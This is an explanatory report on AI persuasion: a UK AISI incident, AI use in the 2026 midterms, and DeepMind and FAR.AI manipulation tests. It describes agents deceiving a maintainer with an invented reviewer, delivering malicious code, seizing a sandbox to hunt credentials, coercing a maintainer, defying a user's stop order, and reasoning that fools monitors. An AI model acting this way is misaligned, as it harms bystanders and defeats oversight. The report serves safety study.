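A credible warning can outweigh this kind of support. If someone is 30 times as likely to raise the alarm about malicious code as about safe code, their warning divides the odds in the example by 30, from 12 to 1 down to 0.4 to 1. The maintainer's confidence that the code is safe drops to 29%, compared with 12% without the false approval. The invented reviewer still raises the maintainer's confidence, but probably not enough to get the code accepted.

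### Why the attempt failed

Something similar happened on GitHub, where someone who had come across the agent's program thought it looked suspicious, tested it in an isolated environment, and warned the maintainer about the proposed change. The maintainer then closed the proposal. GitHub's standard precautions for first-time contributors also required someone to approve the automatic checks on the code before they ran, and nobody did.

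UK AISI calls the margin between failure and success narrow in several cases, because it depended on alert people rather than on a technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. For example, when the suspicious user briefly ran the program in an isolated environment, the agent gained control of that environment and began looking for login credentials. If the user had been less careful and run the program on an ordinary computer, the agent might have found some.

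The institute's own monitoring didn't protect the maintainer either. The unauthorised activity began on 25 July, but the institute didn't notice it until 28 July, when general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. The institute ended all the runs within an hour of the alert and found no evidence of real-world harm. It is now building a system in which a second model checks each action before the agent carries it out. Such checks are difficult in hacking exercises, where permitted and forbidden actions can look much the same. A message to a stranger might be easier to flag than an attack on a computer, if the exercise gives the agent no reason to write to anyone.

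The agent did well at tasks that need little social skill, such as finding people, opening accounts and estimating when somebody would be online, but it failed to earn a suspicious person's trust. This fits the argument that agents may improve at reaching people faster than at persuading them, though one failure isn't enough to establish that agents are bad at earning trust.

### Whether it took the maintainer for a real person

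The agent's attempt to fool the maintainer is less worrying if it thought the maintainer was a simulated character in the exercise. Its reasoning during the incident was inconsistent on this. It rejected one attack on a public software library because real people might suffer, and shortly before proposing the malicious change it wrote that "it seems more likely that we're actually in 2026 and GitHub is genuinely real." But in its notes, it called the developers "personas" and treated them as part of the exercise.

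The institute and Anthropic each published a follow-up investigation on 23 October. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) examines how alignment failures, in which the model fails to act as intended and respect the limits it has been given, contributed to the incident.

When the record of an agent's work grows too long for the model's input, the model writes a summary and continues from that. Järviniemi and colleagues, who carried out the institute's investigation, took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the accounts were older than the exercise, that the developers were real people, and that they were outside the authorised targets.

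They had the model either continue the task from each version or answer questions about it. A simulator without internet access supplied the results of the model's actions. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But when it continued the task, the clarifications made no difference. Even with all 16, it carried on with the attack in all 25 runs, either acting against the maintainer or preparing to.

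The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and the agent carried on in fewer runs, three out of 25. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 4% to 30%. An explicit prohibition evidently works much better than information about the target, though it doesn't always stop the agent. It might work better still in the user's instructions, where such limits usually appear, than in a summary of the agent's own work.

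Five of the six models that the researchers compared with Mythos 5 were inconsistent too. They often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that an attack would harm a real person. But this result depends on the wording of the question. When the researchers instead asked whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

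### Reasons that always favoured the attack

Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues compiled 15 kinds of invalid justification and counted how often they appeared in the models' answers. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for Anthropic's coding assistant as a sign that the project was a trap for the exercise, although many human programmers keep such a file. In 49%, it cited an invitation to contribute, which is also common. In 17%, it argued that a real exercise would never authorise an attack on a bystander, so this maintainer couldn't be one. That argument assumes the exercise had authorised the attack, which is the point in dispute.

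All the invalid reasons supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 also gave that answer more often the longer it had been attacking, even though the evidence it had found by then usually pointed the other way. Another model assessed this evidence in 25 runs and judged that it counted against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs and for a link in one.

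The researchers call this motivated reasoning, meaning reasoning shaped by the conclusion that would let the model finish its task. They suspect it arose because training rewarded models for completing tasks, whether or not they reasoned correctly. Their evidence for this is indirect because they didn't have details of the training. A model's written reasoning may also not reflect what determines its behaviour. But Mythos 5 made these errors more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so incompetence is a poor explanation for the pattern.

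Such reasoning could also mislead the people or systems that supervise an agent, even if the agent isn't trying to persuade them. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, Anthropic said that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour in the institute's test immediately. But after a separate incident in one of its own exercises, Anthropic found that one of its monitors would probably have missed what Mythos 5 did, because the model's reasoning made the actions look justified.

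### Newer models and the problem of knowing they are in a test

Anthropic's follow-up, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), examined all nine Mythos 5 runs in which the model had gone too far. Anthropic also restarted the most serious run from one point to see what different models would do. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of its replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models.

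To find out whether the behaviour depended on this particular exercise, Järviniemi and colleagues created 100 simulated hacking challenges and ran eight models through them. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason it gave in its reasoning when it stopped short:

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for stopping short |
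|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

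These figures are for malicious code, which an agent can sometimes deliver without persuading anyone. The researchers also recorded whether agents created a fake identity and whether they influenced a human reviewer. Opus 4.8 created a fake identity in 27% of its runs but influenced a reviewer in 6%. In most of those runs it reached its input limit before the test ended, which may explain the gap. The two rates were closer together for the other models.

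GPT-5.5 never attempted a delivery, mainly because it ran into obstacles that a more capable model might get past. OpenAI's next two models in the table attempted deliveries in 7% and then 32% of runs. The rate also rose from 8% for Opus 4.8 to 60% for the more capable Mythos 5. If nothing else changes, better agents may attack more often just because they are able to.

Anthropic's later models did not follow this pattern, but it is unclear why. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models did so much more often. A model that recognises such a test may behave well for that reason, in which case its good behaviour would reveal little about what it does elsewhere. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better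 training or this awareness explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently credit training.

The figure for GPT-6 Astra could be wrong in the other direction. In 89% of its runs, it correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated. It might be more careful if it thought real people were involved.

### A by-product of the task or of the test

UK AISI regards the deception as a by-product of pursuing the task. On this view, the agent lied to a maintainer as another way to complete the task after others had failed. Barnes expected something similar of AI systems that could make long plans, but she had in mind systems that seek power, while this agent was only trying to finish an exercise.

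One can also see the incident as an artefact of the test. The institute had asked for hacking, removed the filters, and accidentally made the task look impossible in some runs. Hacking exercises can include simulated people whom the attacker is supposed to fool. Semafor's *Anthropic, OpenAI models attempt to fool humans* notes that the agents were in a sense doing what they had been asked to do, but contrasts their conduct with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave, which says that Claude should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive."

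The follow-up experiments suggest that both the test and the model contributed. Most other models attacked far less than Mythos 5 did in the replays, so the test alone is unlikely to be responsible. But an explicit prohibition prevented most of Mythos 5's attacks, so the missing instruction probably mattered a good deal. The filters might have mattered less for persuasion, since a false endorsement contains no malicious code for a hacking filter to detect.

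The motivated reasoning also appeared outside the institute's setup. In September, Anthropic examined separate incidents in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access when it was actually online. Anthropic found a similar bias towards treating real targets as simulated, though those incidents involved no obvious attempt to con people. All of this evidence comes from hacking exercises, and the institute can't yet say how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

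### Agents outside the laboratory

In February 2026, outside of any test, an AI agent known as MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used code library for drawing charts, and a human maintainer rejected it. The agent then published a personal attack on him. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, describe this as an attempt to coerce him into reversing the decision. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that gives a model broad permissions and tools for personal use.

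Each agent tried to get a maintainer to accept its code. Mythos 5 invented people who agreed with it, while the matplotlib agent publicly attacked the maintainer's reputation. El-Sayed and colleagues would probably call the second approach coercion rather than persuasion if the maintainer had reason to fear the consequences of refusing. An agent with no reputation to protect risks little by publishing such an attack, but a human contributor who did so might find it hard to get code accepted anywhere else.

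The case weakens the view that agents act against maintainers only when testers remove safeguards and set impossible tasks. But it is a single case, and an agent's owner can shape its conduct with standing instructions, so the case doesn't show what the underlying model would do without them.

Unrequested persuasion can be honest. Lynch and colleagues also placed agents in fictional workplaces to look for ways they might misbehave. In one run, GPT-5.5 was helping the founder of a failed company pay back investors when it found signs that he had hidden a $35,000 payment to himself. He told it to stop acting, but it later wrote to warn the investors not to rely on his figures. A rule against contacting outsiders without permission would have prevented both this warning and Mythos 5's invented reviewer, while a rule against lying would have prevented only the reviewer. A rule against lying might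 not have prevented the attack on the matplotlib maintainer either, since a personal attack can be effective without any false statements.

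## AI campaigning in the 2026 US midterm elections

In the midterm elections of November 2026, American campaigns used AI on a large scale for the first time, both to make advertisements and to hold text-message conversations with voters. A campaign has to persuade thousands of people, most of whom would rather be left alone, whereas an agent that needs one maintainer's approval can spend 34 hours on him. The elections offer only a rough test of whether persuasion in experiments carries over to ordinary life, because nobody designed them as a test and there was no control group.

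### Advertisements made with AI

Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads, according to NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026), which cites the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising. Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that this was more than 3,000 times the figure for the 2024 elections. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026) puts total ad spending at over $7 billion, so AI-generated ads made up about 2.7% of it.

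The true share is probably higher. In *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026), the Wesleyan Media Project says it finds AI ads through disclaimers, news reports and its researchers' own viewing, and inevitably misses some. Of the spending it had identified by early September, 78% went on ads with no AI disclaimer.

More than 90% of the $187 million supported Republicans, many of whom lost. One ad showed four left-wing politicians inside a Trojan horse labelled "DEFINITELY NOT COMMUNISM" on its way to take over Michigan. The strategists NHPR interviewed didn't think such ads had swayed many voters. Basil Smikle, a Democratic strategist, thought the ads were often too absurd and that true stories told by real people work better. A programmer in Dallas remembered nothing about the AI ads he saw except that they were clearly fake.

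Candidates' defeats are weak evidence of whether AI ads work. In the Texas Republican primary for the Senate, an AI ad supporting Ken Paxton showed his rival John Cornyn dancing with a Democratic congresswoman, and Paxton won. His side also made several deepfakes of James Talarico, who beat him in the general election. Judging by results alone, we would have to conclude that AI ads worked in the primary but no longer worked by November.

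These ads also differ from what researchers have tested. AI supplied the pictures and voices, but the ads were still ordinary videos, which can't answer a viewer's objection or offer many more facts. If they failed, that mainly shows that cheap video isn't enough to persuade voters.

### Conversations by text message

The chatbots that texted voters were much more like the ones in experiments. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes how they worked. Campaigns gave vendors their speeches, press releases and websites, and the chatbot from one vendor, Convos, discussed only that material. At Vector Political, a Democratic firm, a second model checked each answer before it went out. Convos also scored each voter from 0 (despises the candidate) to 100 (ready to work for the campaign), and campaigns used the scores to decide whom to contact again.

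These systems, which their vendors call agents, did little of what an agent could do. In KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026), the Republican strategist Eric Wilson says a human almost always writes and sends the first message, and the AI takes over if someone answers. The AI doesn't search the web for better arguments or look for people to approach.

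Most people never answered. The table includes a race for the Wisconsin Supreme Court, in which, as Wisconsin Public Radio reports, an AI assistant texted undecided voters in support of Chris Taylor:

| Campaign | Texts or recipients | Response | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ace Parsi, Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia | 23,000 | About 400 conversations | 1.7% |
| All of Vector Political's work in this election cycle | Over 3 million | Over 35,000 conversations | About 1.2% |
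| Defend Our Courts, Wisconsin | Over 1.1 million | Over 10,000 replies | About 0.9% |

The people who answered may have been quite interested. Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector, told CBS News that 10% to 20% of people who reply stay in the conversation for at least an hour. This is the firm's claim about repliers in general, though Tadepalli applies it to Parsi's campaign. Santalucia had given KERA News a different version in July, saying that 5% to 10% of people respond and 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. A response rate of 5% fits the table only if most replies never become conversations, perhaps because people are asking the campaign to stop texting. An hour of texting can include long pauses, so the "hour" may amount to about ten messages.

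### Experiments with voters in three countries

None of these campaigns reported how many voters it persuaded. The best available estimate comes from experiments that David Rand and colleagues published in *Nature* in December 2025. In these experiments, AI chatbots argued for a leading candidate before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. Participants knew they were talking to an AI. The US experiment had 2,306 participants, and its median conversation lasted about six minutes.

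CBS News reports that chatbots supporting Kamala Harris moved Trump supporters nearly 4 points towards her on a scale of 0 to 100, and chatbots supporting Donald Trump moved Harris supporters 2.3 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the shifts among opponents were as large as 10 points, according to the Nigerian newspaper Vanguard. About one in 25 American participants, and roughly one in ten in the other two countries, changed their answer when asked how they would vote if the election were held that day. Rand cautions that a stated intention isn't a vote. In the United States, a third of the effect remained after a month.

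As in the British experiments, facts seem to have mattered, since chatbots were far less persuasive when the researchers told them not to use facts. Chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims, which Rand attributes to inaccuracies in the right-leaning material that the models learned from.

### What a million texts could achieve

These figures make it possible to fill in the formula from the general argument, which multiplies contacts, engagement, effect and persistence. If a campaign texts a million people and 1.7% of them respond, it gets 17,000 conversations. That is more than the British canvassers who competed against AI had typically had in their entire careers. The table below assumes that each conversation works as well as the pro-Harris chatbots did on Trump supporters, that one person in 25 switches, and that a third of both effects lasts a month:

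| | Day before the election | A month before |
|---|---|---|
| Total shift | 68,000 points | About 23,000 points |
| Average over everyone texted | 0.07 points | 0.02 points |
| People who switch candidates | 680 | About 230 |
| Change in the winning margin | 1,360 votes | About 450 votes |

The first two rows measure attitudes and the last two measure votes, and there is no fixed way to convert one into the other. Each person who switches from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two votes. These estimates are probably too high because they treat people who answer a campaign's text like paid study participants who opposed the candidate, when many of them may already support the candidate.

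The people who stay for an hour don't add much to the total persuasive effect. If 15% of the people who reply stayed that long, and their conversations were five times as persuasive as the others, the total would rise by only 60%. Doubling the share of people who reply would raise it by 100%.

Ordinary campaign texts might have a larger effect. According to Northeastern Global News, researchers found that campaign texts raised turnout by 0.25 percentage points in the 2018 midterms, or 2,500 extra voters for every million people texted. If a campaign texts only its own supporters, nearly all of those extra votes go to its candidate, a larger gain than any in the table. A chatbot's first message is also a text, so a campaign that uses one might get both effects. Either effect could decide a very close race, but neither would have changed the result of an election that Democrats won by a wide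 margin.

AI's other possible advantage is lower cost. Simon cites the published version of an estimate by Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a chatbot and $100 with the usual methods. However, the estimate counts people as persuaded if they came to support a policy, such as lower college fees for undocumented immigrants, even if they didn't change their vote. If $100 of advertising bought a vote, the $7 billion that campaigns spent would have bought 70 million votes. In a real election, the two sides' ads largely cancel out, and their effects fade.

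The estimated saving also doesn't come from chatbots being more persuasive than ads. Chen and colleagues tested chatbots against real campaign ads of 30 to 60 seconds on three issues and found no consistent evidence that the chatbots were more persuasive. In Rand's experiments with candidates, chatbots had larger effects than political ads typically have, but Chen and colleagues' comparison is more direct because they tested chatbots and ads in the same experiment.

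### Attention, trust and settled opinions

Simon, Tadepalli and Linch think that AI is much less persuasive in the real world than in experiments. Simon says that getting someone's attention is difficult, and changing a view they already hold is harder. Tadepalli adds that people in experiments tend to treat the AI as a trustworthy source, and that people who volunteer for experiments probably don't hold their beliefs very strongly.

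The evidence on attention is strong, since about 98 or 99 of every 100 people ignored the chatbots. The evidence on trust is more mixed. Some voters clearly dislike political AI, and Parsi told CBS News that he had phoned everyone who expressed concern about his campaign's use of it. But when Chen and colleagues randomly had their chatbot present itself as a human or as an AI, the label made no difference to how far people's views moved. An AI label may therefore do a campaign little harm once a conversation has begun. It could still discourage people from answering, which the experiment didn't measure.

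Rand's results fit the argument about settled opinions. The effects were smallest in the American presidential race, where most voters had probably made up their minds about Trump years earlier. Human campaigners have the same problem. Kalla and Broockman (2017) reviewed 49 field experiments and concluded that contact from campaigns has minimal persuasive effects in general elections. An AI could therefore be clearly better than a professional canvasser and still win very few votes.

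Campaigns' limited use of the technology partly explains the lack of visible effects on which Linch relies. Convos had worked with ten campaigns in 2025 and with about 50 by July 2026. The consultant Katie Harbath told CBS News that campaigns were still experimenting.

The campaigns also behaved fairly well. Parsi's chatbot told voters it was an AI, and Convos kept to approved material. Linch argues that the covert Reddit experiment, in which an AI posed as an abuse survivor, is in some ways a more realistic test, because people who use AI for a serious abuse of power won't follow the rules either. The midterms are therefore weak evidence of what a determined manipulator could achieve.

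### What the polling errors can show

Tadepalli finds the election results the most compelling evidence. If AI messages had changed minds, the side that used them most should have gained from a late swing that polls partly missed. Republicans did most of the AI advertising, but Democrats beat their polls. Pew Research Center's *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (2026) found that polls had understated the Democratic margin by an average of about four points across 27 races for governor and senator.

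One problem with this argument is that a mid-October poll already reflects any persuasion by ads in September, so only persuasion in the last weeks could make the polls wrong. The Wesleyan Media Project had identified about $20 million of AI advertising by May and $80 million by early September. The final polls should have picked up most of any effect those ads had.

Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, argues that the polls were wrong because pollsters misjudged who would vote, although they reached the right people and measured their preferences about correctly. In 2026, Harris's 2024 voters turned out at about 1.14 times the rate of Trump's. Morris's own final poll was based on a ratio of 1.06, which by itself understated the Democrats by about 3.5 points. Other pollsters made similar mistakes. In 25 cases where a poll's figure for likely voters was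 more Republican than its figure for all registered voters, the likely-voter figures missed the result by 4.4 points on average, compared with 2.6 for registered voters.

If Morris is right, most of the polling error did not come from people changing their minds. In his final poll, 9% of Trump's 2024 voters who said they would definitely vote planned to support a Democrat for the House. In a survey of people who had voted, the share was 7%. Effective Republican messages late in the campaign would have lowered the share, but the difference is within the margin of error. Pew Research Center considers it far too early to say what caused the errors, since data on who voted take time to compile.

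Tadepalli's reasoning supports the opposite conclusion equally well. The texting campaigns with published figures were all run by Democrats or by a group that had supported Democratic-aligned judges, so one could argue that Democrats beat their polls because their chatbots worked. That is clearly a bad argument in the case of Parsi, whose chatbot talked to about 400 people.

An effect of AI ads of any plausible size would be impossible to see in the polling errors. In Georgia, 93% of ad spending in the second half of October was pro-Democratic, according to the Wesleyan Media Project, and polls underestimated the Democratic Senate candidate by almost 10 points. In Texas, only a third of the spending was pro-Democratic, yet polls underestimated the Democrat by about 9 points. If the errors don't track advertising as a whole, they can't be used to measure the effect of the few per cent that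 involved AI. At most, they make it unlikely that AI ads produced a huge late swing to the Republicans.

A campaign could learn much more by randomly assigning neighbourhoods to receive texts from a chatbot, ordinary texts or no texts, and then comparing the votes in the three groups.

### Covert influence operations

Covert operations are a tougher test of the sceptics' view because the people running them have fewer scruples. Tadepalli relies on OpenAI's first report, which found no successful covert operations, but that report dates from 2024, when models were much worse at using tools.

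Tadepalli also mentions a newer case in which the watchdog group the Midas Project found hundreds of fake accounts arguing against export controls and for letting the chipmaker Nvidia sell to China. Tadepalli doubts that an unknown account posting a slick one-liner has ever changed anyone's mind. That impression is plausible but isn't based on measurement.

Company reports are also selective, because each can include only the operations the company has detected among its own users. They leave out operations that avoid detection or run open models on private hardware. Asking whether anyone has seen effective AI persuasion online is a poor way to look for it, because people persuaded by a fake account usually don't know it was fake. None of this shows that successful operations exist, but their absence from the reports is weaker evidence than it seems.

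### How agents could reach more voters

The reply to the sceptics is that agents might find better ways to start a conversation. The chatbots in the midterms relied on the least promising way, an unexpected text from a politician.

In a 2026 *Science* article on malicious AI swarms, Schroeder and colleagues expect coordinated accounts to join the communities where people already talk. A comment in a local group has an advantage over a text from a chatbot because it can influence people who never reply. In the study of 19 models, a written message had nearly the same effect a month later as a conversation. By those figures, a message read properly by 1.8% of recipients would have about the same effect as conversations with 1.7% of them, although the readers in that study were paid.

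There is good evidence that AI can do the separate parts of this work. The Reddit accounts changed some people's minds, and Claude Mythos 5 invented a supportive reviewer without being asked. But nobody has shown that a swarm can change a community's opinions, let alone the result of an election. Using many accounts also gives defenders more chances to notice a pattern, and if they discover one account, it could expose the rest.

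There is less evidence that building long relationships with voters helps win elections. Santalucia described one woman who, after 30 to 45 minutes with Vector's chatbot, told it about coming to terms with her parents' racism. The woman said she had never told anyone before and that the chatbot had asked the right questions. The story shows that a campaign's chatbot can win someone's confidence, but a vendor picked it from more than 35,000 conversations. The week-long romance-fraud experiment is better evidence that AI can win trust, though it was very small and did not involve politics.

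A relationship also can't begin until someone answers, so it would raise the effect only among the 17,000 people in the example who replied. Suppose regular contact preserved their full 4-point shift for a month, instead of letting two thirds of it fade. The total on election day would be 68,000 points, the same as if the campaign had waited and talked to them the day before the election.

Repeated contact could be more useful for finding out whom to talk to. Kalla and Broockman describe how Working America, a group that canvasses for Democrats, ran experiments early in a campaign to find voters who were open to persuasion. In one state, choosing voters this way gained 5.6 more votes in the presidential race per 100 conversations than choosing them by polls and intuition. At that rate, 17,000 conversations would yield about 950 extra votes. The canvassers were human, but an agent could run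 many such experiments cheaply, and Convos already collects a score for every voter it talks to. The Republican strategist Brendan Steinhauser told NHPR that he expects consultants to use the data from 2026 to aim AI ads at particular people in the next election.

The most promising route to voters may be the assistants that people already use and trust, because the voter starts the conversation. About half of American adults used AI chatbots by June 2026, up from a third in 2024, and roughly a quarter used them daily, according to a Pew survey cited in States United's *AI and Elections* (2026). Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026), a survey of 1,892 people, found that 15% of voters planned to get political information from chatbots. Out of a million voters, that is 150,000 people, almost nine times as many as would answer a campaign's text. If a slant in the assistant's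 answers moved each of them by half a point, the total would be 75,000 points, slightly more than the texting campaign could achieve at best.

Assistants do sometimes give voting advice. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a Los Angeles voter who wanted to stop the Republican Spencer Pratt from becoming mayor. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than another candidate, Nithya Raman. Pratt lost and both Bass and Raman advanced to the next round, so the advice made no difference to who advanced. Claude was also helping with a goal the voter had chosen herself, unlike the chatbots in Rand's experiments, which argued for a fixed position on someone else's behalf.

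A company that builds an assistant could give it such a position, but so far there is no evidence from the midterms that any did. Campaigns could influence assistants more indirectly. A study described in NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* found that chatbots gave a more coherent account of the Republicans' economic message than of the Democrats'. The study suggests that models are more likely to reproduce a message coherently when a party presents it consistently across its own material, official records and the news. An agent that published the same message in hundreds of places might therefore influence what assistants tell voters without contacting voters itself. Neither the study nor the surveys measured whether those answers change anyone's vote.

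## Google DeepMind's manipulation tests and the thresholds set for persuasion

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has run some of the most detailed tests of how well AI models can manipulate people. Since September 2025 it has also had a threshold for manipulation that can lead it to add safeguards or delay a release. Akbulut and colleagues tested the laboratory's model Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments with 10,101 people: 3,749 in the US, 3,590 in the UK and 2,762 in India.

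### Policies, investments and supplements

The experiments covered three subjects. In public policy, participants considered a proposal such as letting the police use live facial recognition in public places. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a stable fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two food supplements, for example a sleeping tablet that works quickly but leaves some people groggy and a gentler one that takes over an hour to work.

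About a third of the participants read one-sided cards, and the rest had at least five exchanges with Gemini. The researchers told one version of Gemini to use manipulative tactics and gave the other only a hidden goal.

Afterwards, participants could sign a petition or ask to speak to a financial or health adviser. They could also give part of a bonus to a campaign group, stake it on their investment plan or exchange it for a trial of the supplement. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were invented, but participants believed the money was at stake when they made these choices.

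The table compares Gemini with the cards:

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral or sympathetic people became more convinced | More often with both versions | More often with both, especially the one told to manipulate | Less often with the hidden-goal version |
| Opponents crossed the midpoint | More often with both versions | More often with both versions | More often only with the version told to manipulate |
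| People signed the petition or asked for advice | More often with both versions | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| People committed money | No clear difference | More often with both versions | No clear difference |

Gemini was most effective in finance and least effective in health. The health result may be partly due to the cards, which presented arguments as focus-group reviews and were more persuasive than the cards on the other subjects. Participants also found Gemini more repetitive and less knowledgeable about health, perhaps because its safety training made it stick closely to its instructions. So the experiments don't show that people are harder to manipulate about their health.

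Outcomes also varied by country on every measure and in every subject. There was a clear difference in 22 of the 24 comparisons between India and either the United States or Britain. Indian participants were more likely to take action on policy and health, although fewer of them became more convinced. Americans and Britons usually responded similarly.

These comparisons pool the groups within each country, so they don't isolate the effect of talking to Gemini. Indian participants may be more willing to sign petitions, and the policies and funds also differed between countries. But a developer that tested a model only on British opinions about policy would be taking a risk if it assumed the results applied to Indian investors.

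### Manipulating more often without persuading more people

In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies from the version told to manipulate contained at least one manipulative tactic, compared with 8.8% from the version with only a hidden goal. The most common tactics were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, and "othering" (portraying a group as alien or hostile).

If each reply had an independent 8.8% chance of containing a manipulative tactic, about 37% of five-reply conversations would contain at least one (1 − 0.912⁵). At 30.3%, about 84% would. The true figures are probably lower, because tactics are likely to cluster in certain conversations, but a model evidently manipulates fairly often even without being instructed to.

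Yet in public policy, the two versions did about equally well on every measure. In the other subjects, the instruction to manipulate made a clear difference to only a few outcomes. Akbulut and colleagues also found that appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change in people's views and actions, while othering and attempts to make people distrust their surroundings were associated with more change in their beliefs.

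These correlations don't show which tactics work. Gemini may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting, in which case the resistance would explain both the appeal and the failure to persuade. The researchers also examined many combinations of tactic and outcome without correcting for the number of tests, and they revised the results after finding an error in how they filtered the data.

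The two versions probably had similar success because both gave people arguments. In the study of 19 models, the number of factual claims explained much of the persuasive effect. If the same was true here, adding guilt to a few more replies would make little difference. The experiments didn't test this explanation.

Manipulative replies don't reliably predict whether people change their minds, so developers can't count them automatically before a release instead of recruiting thousands of people. Replacing the people with simulated users doesn't work well either, because Gemini used manipulative tactics more often with simulated users than with real ones.

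Akbulut and colleagues still think failed attempts are worth counting. In their view, trying to bypass someone's reasoning wrongs that person even if it doesn't change their mind. And an attempt that fails with one person might succeed with someone more vulnerable.

### Whether a model will argue for something terrible

A model can also refuse to persuade, and the research organisation FAR.AI measures how often models agree to try. In its test, a model receives a position to argue for and a person's written objection to it, and the researchers record whether the reply attempts to persuade. The topics range from whether cake is better than pie to recruitment for terrorism.

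In August 2025, FAR.AI found a gap in the safety training of many leading models. They almost always refused direct requests for help with a serious crime, but readily tried to persuade someone else to commit one. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, repeated the test in February 2026 with newer models:

| Developer | Model | Attempts to persuade on clearly harmful topics |
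|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | Nearly all |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1 | Close to zero |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | Close to zero |

The topics in the table include mass murder, torture and child sexual abuse. The OpenAI and Anthropic models refused less often when the topic was conspiracy theories or undermining human control of AI, turning down only 15% to 20% of requests. Earlier models had hardly ever refused such requests.

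The instructions put some pressure on the models by describing the test as research and telling the model to persuade as if its life depended on it. Without those two sentences, Gemini 3 Pro still tried to persuade in 75% of cases. Its reasoning setting had a larger effect. On clearly harmful topics, it tried about 90% of the time when set to reason briefly and about 25% when set to reason at length. Successive versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro had also varied widely in how often they tried. The low rates for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 show that developers can largely prevent this behaviour, but all three companies have since released newer models, so the ranking may have changed.

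Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) is more reassuring. Outside testers sent the model about 75,000 prompts on topics such as extremism and harm to democracy, and few of its replies were overtly harmful. Both findings could be correct if most of those prompts asked for harmful content directly, since FAR.AI found that models are much better at refusing such requests. The report doesn't describe the prompts in enough detail to tell whether they did.

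A model that passes FAR.AI's test could still manipulate people for an ordinary purpose. The resident who wants Market Street closed to cars isn't asking for anything extreme, so an agent has no reason to refuse the task. The test doesn't measure whether the agent then invents three worried parents.

### How a test result becomes a decision

Google DeepMind first published its rules for responding to dangerous AI abilities in May 2024. Version 3.0 was the first to include harmful manipulation, according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*. The wording below comes from version 3.1, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026.

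The rules are built around critical capability levels, which are abilities that could lead to severe harm if nothing is done about them. A model reaches the level for manipulation if it meets all of these conditions:

- It can change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially.
- It can do so in high-stakes contexts that the company has identified.
- The change happens "over the course of interactions with the model".
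- The likely result is additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.

Google DeepMind calls this level exploratory because research on severe harm from manipulation is at an early stage. It says it may change the level substantially.

Before the first public release of a new leading model, Google DeepMind runs "early warning evaluations", whose results can affect the release. It compares the results with an alert threshold meant to give warning before a model reaches the critical level. If a model crosses the alert threshold, experts assess how close it is to the critical level and draw up a response, which can include moving the alert threshold if they judge that the risk is acceptable and the critical level is still far away.

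If a model reaches the critical level, the company adds safeguards, such as training the model to refuse, monitoring its use and closing abusive accounts. Staff then write a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal body has to accept the safety case before public release.

This process leaves a lot to judgment. When the company decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider whether a rival has already released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, since its own release would then add little risk. That reasoning is sound for a single release, but if every developer followed it, the least careful one would in effect set the standard for all of them.

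In April 2026, the company also introduced tracked capability levels for harms that are significant but not severe. It set them for misalignment and for weapons such as biological ones, but not for manipulation. An AI that regularly talked people into bad investments might therefore cause a good deal of harm without reaching any level in these rules, although other Google policies could apply.

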